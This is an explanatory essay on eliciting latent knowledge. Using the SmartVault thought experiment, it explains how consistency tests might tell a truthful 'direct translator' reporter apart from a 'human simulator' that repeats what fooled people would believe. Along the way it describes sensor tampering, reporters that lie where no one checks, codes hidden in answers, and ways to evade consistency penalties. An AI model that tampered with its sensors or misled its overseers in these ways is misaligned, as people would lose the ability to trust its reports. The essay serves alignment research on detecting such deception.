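# Consistency tests for detecting a deceptive reporter in eliciting latent knowledge

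## A model that predicts sensor readings and a reporter that answers questions about them

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including facts that its sensors do not show. "Latent" means hidden from whoever asks the questions. The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem can arise even when the model's sensors are no better than its developers'. A person watching a drone's laser-scanner feed sees a cloud of points, while the drone's software may work out from the same points how far away a wall is.

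A model trained to answer questions can learn to give the answers people would reach by themselves, which are wrong whenever those people have been fooled. Consistency tests try to catch such a model by checking whether its answers to many questions could all be true together. These tests are appealing because they don't require a list of correct answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter most.

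### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a toy case in which a building called the SmartVault uses many actuators, which can be combined in complicated ways, to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

The predictor at the core of that system takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate some of the forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences to find one whose forecast has a high predicted rating. The owner needs to understand the footage but not the actions.

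A plan that keeps the thief out produces footage of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a picture in front of the camera. Tampering means changing sensors or measurements so that they show a good outcome that did not happen. Nobody has to intend it, because the search picks plans by their footage, and tampering can score as well as real protection.

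More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend such precautions, but they do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors at once, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. They turn to the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts the footage from a camera that no longer shows the room, something in its internal state must reflect what happened to the camera.

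The reporter, an extra output head on the predictor, is meant to get that information out. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. With a reliable reporter, the owner could reject a plan if the answer was "no", without understanding how the tampering worked.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell what happened from the footage and the AI's actions, and any tampering is easy to spot. People label these cases and train the reporter to match the labels, hoping it will still answer correctly about plans they can't follow.

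### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the reporter arrives at its answers, and for this one needs some picture of the predictor's insides. Christiano and colleagues assume that it is a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables ("Is the diamond in the room?", "What is the voltage on this wire?") and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each node comes with probabilities for its values given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

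$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

Inference in the net means fixing the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the others. The predictor fixes the first stretch of video and the action sequence, infers everything else, and reads off the second stretch of video.

The people who label the data also have a Bayes net, with different nodes. They see both stretches of video and the actions, infer the values of the other nodes in their net, and answer using the nodes relevant to the question.

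A direct translator converts the predictor's inferred nodes into human ones. Suppose the human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space recording what is there. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human node to match, which gives the value a person should believe. A human simulator takes only the video, the actions and the forecast video from the predictor. It then runs inference in the human net to find what a person watching that footage would believe.

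The direct translator and the human simulator can give very different answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a plan includes a long run of memory accesses that happens to freeze the camera feed on an old frame. The predictor's inference puts 98% on "feed frozen, diamond gone" and 2% on "feed live, diamond in place", and the footage shows a diamond in both cases. The direct translator therefore gives the diamond a 2% chance of being in the room. A person sees nothing odd in the memory accesses. Suppose this person starts out 90% confident that the diamond will stay put, independently puts the chance of a frozen feed at 1 in 1,000, and assumes that a live camera shows a diamond only if there is one. After the person sees the footage, two possibilities remain: the diamond is there (0.9), or it is gone and the feed is frozen (0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001). The person's confidence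 rises to 0.9 / 0.9001, or about 99.99%, which is the human simulator's answer.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrated the same point with two worlds that produce identical footage. The diamond is safe in the first world, but in the second someone has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds.

No real network is a tidy Bayes net, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They argue that nothing about the picture is impossible, and that it would be strange for a method to work on messy, realistic predictors but fail on this simple one. They also concede that they cannot specify in general what the translating functions should be, or even why such functions should exist, though in simple cases like the diamond's location the right translation is clear enough to argue about. The pair of terms has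 since been used beyond the toy case. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, applies it to language models trained to produce outputs that fit what an evaluator can currently observe.

### Why labelled examples do not separate them

The two reporters give the same answer on every training case that people understand and label correctly. They therefore have the same loss, and which one results depends on the kind of function the training process tends to find. This is not guaranteed to be the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a large model of human reasoning, but the size of that model is fixed. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to whatever the predictor has learned, which can become more complicated as the predictor grows. Past some point, the human simulator may well be the simpler function.

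Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label a million cases and the same trick fools them in 200. The human simulator matches all million labels, while the direct translator disagrees with the 200 mistaken ones, so training favors the human simulator. More labels of the same kind would continue to favor it.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, in some training situation, the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the mistakes are learnable and some technical conditions hold, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator. The main condition is that the answer affects only the reward. Mistakes that the model cannot predict do not necessarily have this effect.

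The other theorem covers perfect labels. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts, all of them right. "Is the code correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answers throughout training, but differ later on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer. If the evaluator would err anywhere outside the training situations, and training does not favor one fully capable agent over another, then training may produce the simulator. The theorem does not say how likely this is. The second condition suggests a remedy, which is to add something to training that the simulator does badly on and the direct translator does not. A consistency test is one candidate.

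Christiano and colleagues consider labelling errors the easier half of the problem. One could penalise an answer only when a person finds some alternative clearly better, use AI critics to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, or recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter. They mostly assume perfect labels and ask how to get the direct translator even then.

Another option is to use labellers who know more than the footage shows. A person who operates the vault while trying to fool colleagues knows what happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and an observer checks for three others, a reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong. But a reporter that did the best possible inference in the human net would consider all hundred flaws and get it right. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

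AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, and the builders of a real system should try this. In the worst case it is not enough, because gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains the predictor) may add knowledge to the predictor using less compute than any process of explaining things to people. With the same amount of compute, the predictor could still model physics that people don't understand.

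People who try to adopt whichever model of the world forecasts best run into ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and categories in which a model describes the world, and the best forecasting model may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could forecast footage very well without knowing how to label anything else. The textbook example is a human who thinks in solid objects and a predictor that works with atoms. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, where the predictor's internal structure matches nothing that a person would recognise as a concept. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model and the true model of the environment have the same variables, so their impossibility result holds even without ontology mismatch.

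### What counts as a failure

A wrong answer is not enough to convict a reporter, since the predictor may be wrong too. Christiano and colleagues count a case against a training method when three things hold:

- The model understands the question. It would be enough that it can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question concerns something concrete, and the case is a central one. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a central case of robbery; someone who replaces its atoms one by one with fresh carbon over many years is not.
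- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The typical sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

The last condition matters most, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not formally define knowledge. It instead lists signs that together are strong evidence that the predictor knows a fact, such as the diamond's location. The location has observable effects that people roughly understand. It also matters for the predictor's task, because a different location would have required different forecasts. Some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the location, and this tracking is part of the reason its forecasts are good. In the particular case, that feature makes the model perform much better in the actual world than it would in a world where the reporter's answer was true. None of these signs is strictly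 necessary. The paper's reasoning is that people can recognise clear cases without a definition, and that every method proposed by 2021 failed in clear cases.

Friedl and colleagues define honesty for an agent whose beliefs can be written as a causal model. An answer is honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own model and observations, and truthful if it is the actual value. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. ELK requires honesty in this sense, so a bad reporter is one that gives clearly wrong answers to questions the predictor could answer correctly. The main example is the human simulator.

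### One counterexample is enough

The arguments above about operators, assistants and adopted world models follow a method that Christiano and colleagues describe as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder says what reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can demand more detail and try to show that the scenario is incoherent. If the builder can't show this, the strategy is rejected, even if the scenario is improbable.

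They are this strict partly because a method that works for systems at about human level could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to replace it, and partly because finding a case on paper where a strategy fails takes far less time than implementing the strategy. Christiano personally put the chance that some solution works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

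*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* claims only that feedback which fits the intended lesson also fits a precise model of the process that produces the feedback, and it warns against reading the breaker's scenarios as forecasts. The essay also allows a probabilistic version of the game, in which the builder argues that a strategy will probably work and states the assumptions that make the counterexample unlikely. One commenter objected that the method makes researchers condition on one speculative danger after another, until they are considering only a small set of contorted solutions. On this view, what a network learns from training is partly an empirical question, and experiments could settle much of it before anyone abandons the simple approach.

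That seems right where experiments can detect the failure. A reporter that fails only on tampering nobody notices is harder to catch, because an ordinary experiment would record its wrong answers as correct. To count these failures, the experimenter has to include tampering whose true outcome is known.

Evidence about what usually works differs from a builder's argument. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believed about each case from a large number of their responses. For the best models, a single direct question recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive value, but for weak models it recovered much less. So the stated probabilities of capable models are mostly a good guide to the rest of their behaviour. A breaker could accept these results and still point out that a model might score just as well if its answers and actions all followed what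 people would believe. Similarly, a clever breaker can defeat a consistency test that would still catch most of the bad reporters that training actually produces.

### Misleading without lying

The human simulator can give a false answer about the theft without having noticed it. The predictor's state reflects the theft, but the reporter doesn't use the part that does. It works out its own answer from the footage, much as a person would, and the answer is false because the footage is misleading. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* attributes the fault to the reporter's structure rather than its objective, because a reporter that does its own reasoning and learned from questions people can answer won't be able to answer much harder ones, even if it doesn't reason exactly like a human.

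A model that lies to reach a goal is a different problem. It works out that the diamond is gone but answers "yes" because that serves its goal, and it might answer honestly wherever it expects someone to check. Christiano and colleagues discuss models that pursue their own goals separately, under learned optimisation, and say that this could turn out to contain most of the difficulty. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, by contrast, uses the human simulator to represent a broader failure, which includes systems that adopt good feedback as their goal and manipulate people to get it. Friedl and colleagues' definition of "dishonest" also covers both problems, because it compares the answer with the agent's best guess, regardless of motive.

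The difference between a liar and a plain human simulator matters a lot for testing. A liar has a reason to keep its answers consistent, but the simulator handles each input separately and does nothing to make its answers agree across inputs.

Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and produce nearly the same footage, but the edge of a fake screen has visibly come loose in one and the screen holds in the other. The human simulator reports tampering in the first case and denies it in the second. That pair of answers is suspicious even if nobody knows what happened behind the second screen, and Christiano and colleagues suggested penalising a reporter in training for such inconsistencies. The direct translator draws all its answers from the model that predicted the footage, so they should be about as consistent as that model. The human simulator explains the same footage with a different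 model, so its answers may be inconsistent where the two models disagree about how the world works.

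## Setting up a consistency test

To expose such inconsistencies, someone has to collect many of a reporter's answers and judge whether they make sense together. Christiano and colleagues give a procedure for this in a few lines of pseudocode. They meant it for training reporters, but it also works on one that is already trained.

### From a question to a score

The procedure assumes that the predictor works in two stages. It takes the opening footage and a plan and produces *z*, a list of numbers describing one way events could unfold, and then turns *z* into the rest of the footage. The reporter reads *z* as well, so each *z* is a possible world to ask questions about. The steps are:

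1. Choose a quantity X, described in ordinary language, and list every value it could have.
2. Take an opening stretch of footage and a plan from a stock of such pairs, and have the predictor draw a *z* for them.
3. Ask the reporter which of the listed values best describes X in that world, and add one to the count for that value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then divide each count by the total.
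5. Show the resulting distribution to a person, who scores how implausible it would be for the predictor and a direct translator to produce it.

In symbols, if $r(X, z_i)$ is the reporter's answer in the $i$-th of $N$ worlds, the person sees

$$\hat p(v)=\frac{\text{number of worlds where } r(X,z_i)=v}{N}$$

for each value $v$. Nobody needs to know the true value of X in any of these worlds. Nobody needs to carry out the plans either, because *z* comes from a forecast, so the test can cover plans that would be too dangerous to try. The labelled part of the reporter's training is different. There, people see what happened before they judge an answer, and the *z* comes from a part of the model that has seen it too.

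Here is an example with invented numbers. Let X be the state of any fake screen in front of the camera, with the values "no screen", "screen in place" and "screen visibly loose". Suppose the predictor's state implies that 500 of 10,000 sampled worlds contain a screen, and that 50 of those screens are visibly loose. The direct translator then reports no screen in 9,500 worlds, a screen in place in 450 and a visibly loose screen in 50. The human simulator reports a screen only where a viewer would notice one, so it reports no screen in 9,950 worlds, a screen in place in none and a visibly loose screen in 50. Every screen it reports is loose. A person who understands none of the plans can still find that odd, because screens usually stay in place.

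A judge who looks at the human simulator's answers one at a time cannot detect it, because each answer is what a sensible person would have said about that footage. Christiano and colleagues compare the advantage of asking about many worlds to a result about interactive proofs in complexity theory. A weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because neither prover knows what the verifier asked the other.

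*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes an early experiment that supports the same conclusion. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters examined honest and deceptive solutions written by GPT-5. The deceptive solutions fooled the judge when it graded them directly. But they scored lower on a measure of how well solutions fit together, after accounting for how likely the judge found each one alone.

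The screen example works partly because the reporter has to pick one best description. If a human simulator could give probabilities instead, and people's beliefs about how common screens are and how often they come loose were accurate, it would assign a probability of about 4.5% to a hidden screen in every unremarkable world. Its average would then match the direct translator's. To catch that reporter, the tester needs a quantity for which people's estimates differ from the predictor's, such as the correlation between tampering and the diamond's safety.

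### What can serve as a constraint

The person's judgement in step 5 depends on some expectation about how the answers should be related, and expectations vary a lot in strength. The strongest are rules of logic. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write them in the general form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\Rightarrow Q(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

If the inputs are related by $P$, the true answers are related by $Q$, so the model's answers must be too. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which.

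*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules of this kind. They include $F(A)+F(\text{not }A)=1$, $F(A)\le F(B)$ whenever A implies B, and $F(A)\,F(B\mid A)=F(A\text{ and }B)$, where $F$ is the forecaster's probability.

Even exact rules need some tolerance, since a model may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues therefore score a violation by the profit that someone betting against the forecaster could guarantee, whatever happened. If the forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and its negation probability $q$, the score is

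$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which is the threshold for a failure. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the required total of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.057. The higher score seems right, because the first answer implies an 11% risk and the second a 1% risk.

For the SmartVault, the tester needs expectations about how the world behaves as well as rules of logic. A human simulator that does its inference correctly draws all its answers about one situation from a single probability model, so the answers obey the rules of logic even when they are false. Christiano and colleagues' basic example of such an expectation is that a block at some position now will very likely be there a moment later, which is an approximate conditional probability.

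People often know less than that, but the test can also use weaker constraints. A person may know only that A is more likely given B than without B, as theft is more likely if someone has forced the door. Or they may be sure only that the probability of A given B is between 0.2 and 0.6. A constraint can also be that two facts are nearly independent given a third. For example, once we know whether the vault has power, learning that the lights are on should barely change the probability that the alarm works.

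Most of these are conditional because the overall frequency of theft in the tally depends on which plans happened to be in the stock, and a person may have no idea what it should be. The chance that a screen comes loose, given that there is one, depends much less on the stock. But estimating a conditional rate can take many draws. If one plan in 1,000 involves a screen, collecting 500 screens takes about half a million draws, and Christiano and colleagues note that an efficient version would need a better way to find worlds where the condition holds. Using fewer screens makes the estimates noisier. An estimate of a true 10% rate is typically off by 1.3 percentage points with 500 screens, and by 4.2 with 50.

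### Random tests and adversarial tests

The simplest way to choose what to test is at random. This also makes it hard for a reporter to prepare, because it cannot predict which other worlds the tester will compare with this one. But random tests may mostly check quantities where nothing is wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest picking quantities adversarially, by looking for those on which the reporter is likely to do badly, and then reweighting the results so that they still estimate the average.

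Fluri and colleagues measured how much searching for inconsistencies can help, using a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights should leave its rating unchanged. In randomly generated positions, the rating changed by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of cases. A genetic algorithm that kept modifying positions to make the inconsistency worse raised that to between 0.08% and 0.2% over three runs. It found more of these severe failures but fewer small discrepancies than random sampling did.

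The adversary can itself be a trained model. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) had a small network place bets against a language model's probabilities. The network could bet on four sets of logically connected statements and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. Its inputs were only the probabilities and surface features like negation words, with no labels showing which sets were connected. The share of its bets on the connected sets rose from about 50% to 75%.

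Christiano and colleagues had no good method for coming up with the list of quantities, and said that in practice they would rely on highly skilled people to devise checks case by case.

### Audit or penalty

A tester can run the procedure as an audit, after training, on a reporter whose training did not involve the score. Or the score can become a consistency penalty:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on labelled questions}+\lambda\times\text{implausibility}$$

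where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts (0.1 in the pseudocode). Christiano and colleagues wanted the penalty, because an audit can only reject a human simulator, while a penalty might make training produce the direct translator in the first place.

But a score that is informative in an audit can stop being informative once someone optimises it. Paleka and colleagues compared language-model forecasters and found that the less consistent ones were also less accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the scoring method. The researchers then made one forecaster more consistent by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers until they fitted together. This improved its consistency on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its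 accuracy.

Fluri and colleagues got a similar result in 2023 by prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while serious disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Those experiments adjusted or prompted models that were already trained. Dragonevskiy instead applied the penalty during training, to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was also learning to answer factual questions correctly. The model's typical violation of the negation rule was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. However, two of the four runs ended up at chance on a separate reasoning test. Dragonevskiy found that a run could fail by giving everything a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

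The remedy was an anchor, an extra loss for wrong probabilities on the consistency-test statements whose truth was known. With the anchor and a weaker penalty, eight of ten runs met the stability criterion. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% of models trained without the anchor or the penalty.

Correct answers to other questions did not keep the model honest on the statements under test. I think this is the only respect in which the result is bad news for ELK, but it is an important one. In the SmartVault, the statements that most need labels to anchor them are about tampering that people cannot detect, and nobody has those labels. A builder who uses a penalty anyway should at least keep some tests out of training, so that an audit with them is still informative.

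### When an honest reporter fails

The constraints come from people's beliefs, some of which are wrong. Suppose people expect between 5% and 30% of fake screens to come loose, but the vault's AI has found an adhesive that fails only 1% of the time. A direct translator reports 1% and fails the test. The tester could widen the range to anything below 90%, so that the direct translator passes and the human simulator, which reports 100%, still fails. But few disagreements between the two reporters are likely to be that large, and a range wide enough to allow for every human error may not exclude anything.

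Ideally, the direct translator would get the lowest possible penalty. Christiano and colleagues thought this would be hard to arrange when the human model has systematic errors, and they had very little idea whether that difficulty ruled out approaches based on consistency.

In an audit, a false alarm leads to an investigation, which may teach the investigators something about adhesives. A penalty does more damage because it pushes the reporter towards answers that fit the mistaken belief. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes covers feedback on individual answers, not scores for whole distributions, but the pressure seems to be the same kind. Adversarial testing may increase this pressure, since a search for surprising answers will also find cases where the predictor is right and people are wrong.

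Rules of logic avoid this problem, but they can still raise false alarms if the questions aren't really negations or paraphrases of each other. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and conceded that a few might still describe different events. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to throw out faulty sets of questions.

Christiano and colleagues had no general definition of consistency. A definition would have to allow for human errors without becoming trivial and specify which situations to average over, and they suspected that it might not be about probabilities at all. They did not see this as the main obstacle, because even with a simple check that the honest reporter passed perfectly, they would not have known how to turn it into a training method that reliably produced that reporter. Focusing on the training problem is reasonable for someone seeking a worst-case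 solution, but most of the work in an audit is deciding what counts as inconsistent.

### Kinds of consistency test

In practice, testers have worked with particular kinds of comparison, each with its own constraints.

| Kind of test | What it holds fixed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Related situations | The question | Answers about different plans or footage, such as two near-identical plans where only one screen comes loose |
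| Time steps | The situation and the plan | Answers about successive moments, such as where the diamond is after 10 minutes and after 11 |
| Measurements | The event being measured | Readings from different sensors, such as several cameras pointed at one pedestal |
| Logic | The facts in question | Answers to logically connected questions, such as a statement and its negation |
| Edits to internal state | The input and the question | Answers before and after someone changes part of the model's internal state |

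## Comparing answers across related situations

### Plans that differ mainly in what a camera can see

A tester can build pairs of plans like the one where the fake screen comes loose and the one where it holds. Suppose a plan produces clean footage of the diamond through steps nobody understands. The tester looks for a small change that would make the predicted footage obviously false, such as showing the diamond floating upside down. Any plan that feeds the camera a false picture must include a step that determines what the picture shows, so changing that step may expose the trick while leaving the rest of the plan the same.

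The tester then asks the same questions about both plans. Both kinds of reporter indicate that something is wrong with the camera in the altered plan, but only the direct translator also reports tampering in the original.

That change of answer is not conclusive, since the altered step might have caused the tampering. If the plans are identical for the first five minutes, the tester can instead ask whether anything moved in front of the lens during the third minute. Apart from chance, the true answer must be the same for both plans, because a later action cannot change it. But the human simulator works backwards from the footage, so it answers that someone probably put up a screen earlier if the picture is impossible, and that nobody did if the picture is clean. The tester can also try other changes of about the same size. If the reporter's answers change only when a viewer would start to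 notice something, they probably depend on what people can see.

This comparison requires a nearby plan in which the tampering shows, and there may not be one. For example, an AI could compute a hash of its next 50,000 actions, which is a short code that almost any change to the actions would alter, and then install a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the hash. If the tester changes action 34,279 to put a different picture on the screen, the device cuts the power and no tampering happens. A less contrived example is a plan that has to cope with a chaotic environment. A different action at step 17 may change which actions are possible at step 140, so two plans that do much the same thing to a camera may share few individual movements.

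Brittle tampering of this kind can make the honest reporter look worse. The direct translator reports tampering in the original plan and none in the altered one, while the human simulator reports none in either. If the vault's owner rejects every plan that looks suspicious next to its neighbours, the brittle plans still get through. This shows only that brittle tampering is possible, which is enough to rule out a guarantee but gives little indication of how often a paired test would work.

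### A correlation between tampering and safety

A tester who cannot find a close pair can still compare many situations that share a feature. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who will take the diamond unless the SmartVault intervenes. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened.

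Some of these plans have a feature X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. A person can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but does not see why it matters, and so still assigns a 1% probability to tampering and 1% to a safe diamond. The predictor has learned that these accesses can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera feed, so given X, it assigns 49% to tampering and 1% to a safe diamond.

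Suppose the predictor treats the two events as independent. Then both happen with probability 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.49%. The diamond looks safe if at least one of them happens, which has probability 49% + 1% − 0.49% = 49.51%. The direct translator passes these probabilities on. Its answers for worlds with X are as follows, with the expected counts in 200 samples in brackets:

| Direct translator | Diamond safe | Diamond gone | Total |
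|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 0.49% (1.0) | 48.51% (97.0) | 49% (98) |
| No tampering | 0.51% (1.0) | 50.49% (101.0) | 51% (102) |
| Total | 1% (2) | 99% (198) | 100% (200) |

The human simulator gets its footage from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in 49.51% of its worlds as well. But it explains that footage with the person's probabilities. If the person also treats the events as independent, they expect both with probability 0.01% and each one alone with probability 0.99%, so they expect the diamond to look safe 1.99% of the time. Once it does look safe, the probability of tampering alone is 0.99 / 1.99, or 49.75%. The probability of a safe diamond alone is the same, and the probability of both is 0.01 / 1.99, or 0.5%. Multiplying each of these by 49.51% gives the simulator's table:

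| Human simulator | Diamond safe | Diamond gone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 0.25% (0.5) | 24.63% (49.3) | 24.88% (49.8) |
| No tampering | 24.63% (49.3) | 50.49% (101.0) | 75.12% (150.2) |
| Total | 24.88% (49.8) | 75.12% (150.2) | 100% (200) |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's chance of both events, but that figure is conditional on the diamond looking safe. The formula in their footnote for the 25% figure also multiplies by the chance that the diamond looks safe, which lowers the joint probability to about 0.25%.

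The tables assume that the simulator gives each answer with the probability the person assigns to it. The simulator might do this by picking one possible world at random each time and answering as if that world were real.

The tester cannot tell from the totals alone which reporter to trust. Both reporters put the rate of tampering far above the person's 1%, but the person already knows that something about X is surprising, because the diamond looks safe 25 times as often as expected. The useful evidence is how often the two events occur together. If the simulator's events were independent, both would happen in 24.88% × 24.88%, or 6.2%, of worlds, which is about 12 of the 200, and the chance of finding one case or none would be below 1 in 10,000. The simulator's expected number is instead half a case. The direct translator reports about one case, which is what independence predicts for its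 own totals.

The simulator's odd pattern comes from how it explains each piece of footage. The diamond looks safe far more often than the simulator's model of the world predicts. Either tampering or a successful defence is enough to explain a safe-looking diamond, so once the simulator has inferred one, the other is unnecessary.

The correlation can also have the opposite sign. If the diamond looked safe in only 1% of worlds with X, half as often as the person expects, the simulator would report both events about twice as often as independence predicts. The tester therefore first has to work out which direction would be suspicious. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the reporter about four facts together (X, tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe) and counting how often each of the 16 combinations of answers occurs. The tester can use these counts to calculate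 how often the diamond looks safe given X, then compare that with the person's estimate to find the direction to penalise. A reporter could still learn to fake the correlations the tester hopes to see.

The real events may be anti-correlated too. For example, the vault might have the resources to defend the diamond or to tamper with the sensors, but never both. The direct translator's answers would then have a correlation of about −0.10, compared with −0.32 for the simulator's, and only the difference between the two is evidence against the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say the simulator will always have the more negative correlation as long as the diamond looks safe more often than people expect.

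That seems too strong. Suppose X helps with defence as much as with tampering, so the predictor assigns each a 25% probability and never predicts both. The direct translator's correlation is then −0.33, slightly more negative than the simulator's. In this case, the person is wrong about how often the diamond will look safe but right about the relative odds of the two explanations. The simulator's overall statistics are therefore about right, although its answers are still wrong in many individual worlds.

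### Rewarding sensitivity and requiring continuity

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ELK algorithms. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Some proposals tried to use comparisons between situations as a training signal.

One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers vary more. The reward could depend on how hard the answers are to predict or on how sensitive they are to the predictor's internal state. The human simulator should score lower on both measures because it gives the same answer for any two worlds with the same footage.

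The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the arbitrary number a program uses to generate random-looking choices. Suppose the footage shows a diamond and a person would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The reporter could look at some irrelevant number in the predictor's state and report tampering if it is positive and a successful defence if it is negative. Its answers would vary a lot with the state but carry no information about the diamond. If the human simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator, this version of it will be too.

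Over many worlds with X, this reporter would produce the table shown above for the human simulator, so the correlation test can catch the reporter even though it does well on a reward for sensitivity.

Other entrants proposed rewarding only answers that a second AI could use, for example to guess the predictor's activations. A reporter can defeat the simplest versions by hiding a code in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions on which people have no firm view. Some proposals therefore limited the possible answers and required them to be consistent, so that the reporter could not make up each one independently. The Center still had a counterexample, though it needed a more pessimistic assumption. A reporter might hide its code in answers about facts that its other answers leave open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A tester can drop irrelevant questions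 like that one, but whenever tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone tampered.

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal to make reporters continuous by penalizing large changes in their answers when the world has changed only a little. In one example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each attempt after that. By the tenth, it goes up in about 1/500 of a second, fast enough to fit between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same event, and the direct translator gives nearly the same answers about them. The human simulator reports the diamond gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth, so the penalty would seem to count against it.

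Defining a small change in the world is difficult. One obvious measure is the distance between two states of the predictor, with the penalty limited to questions where people expect gradual change, such as an object's position. This measure could fail if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but can greatly change the world it describes. The direct translator's answers would then jump between neighbouring states, while the simulator's might be smoother.

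Training the predictor to use a more continuous representation may not help. The Center doubted that such a representation always exists and pointed out that the world can behave discontinuously. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later.

In an audit, the tester can avoid measuring distances inside the predictor by choosing a series of plans that people already know to be similar, as with the robber's screens. However, this method covers only kinds of tampering that people can think of and vary step by step.

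### Chess positions and court cases

Researchers have compared answers in this way for several AI systems whose answers are hard to check. None of these systems was an ELK reporter, but the results suggest roughly how much inconsistency to expect from a system that is merely making mistakes.

Chess is the cleanest case, because a chess program has no reason to mislead anyone about a position. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero in 2023 with four kinds of change that should leave its rating of a position about the same:

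- On 200,000 random boards, they rotated or mirrored the board. The rating moved by more than 0.25, on the scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of cases.
- On 400,000 boards from recorded games, they played the move that Leela recommended. The rating moved that much in 0.2% of cases.
- On another 400,000, they played the only legal move, and the figure was 0.05%.
- They also swapped the two sides' pieces on 400,000 boards, and the figure was 0.01%.

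In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then no chance after the move Leela itself had recommended. Searching eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but some remained. A very strong system can therefore, on rare occasions, contradict itself badly through error alone, so one contradiction in thousands of comparisons does not show that a reporter is lying.

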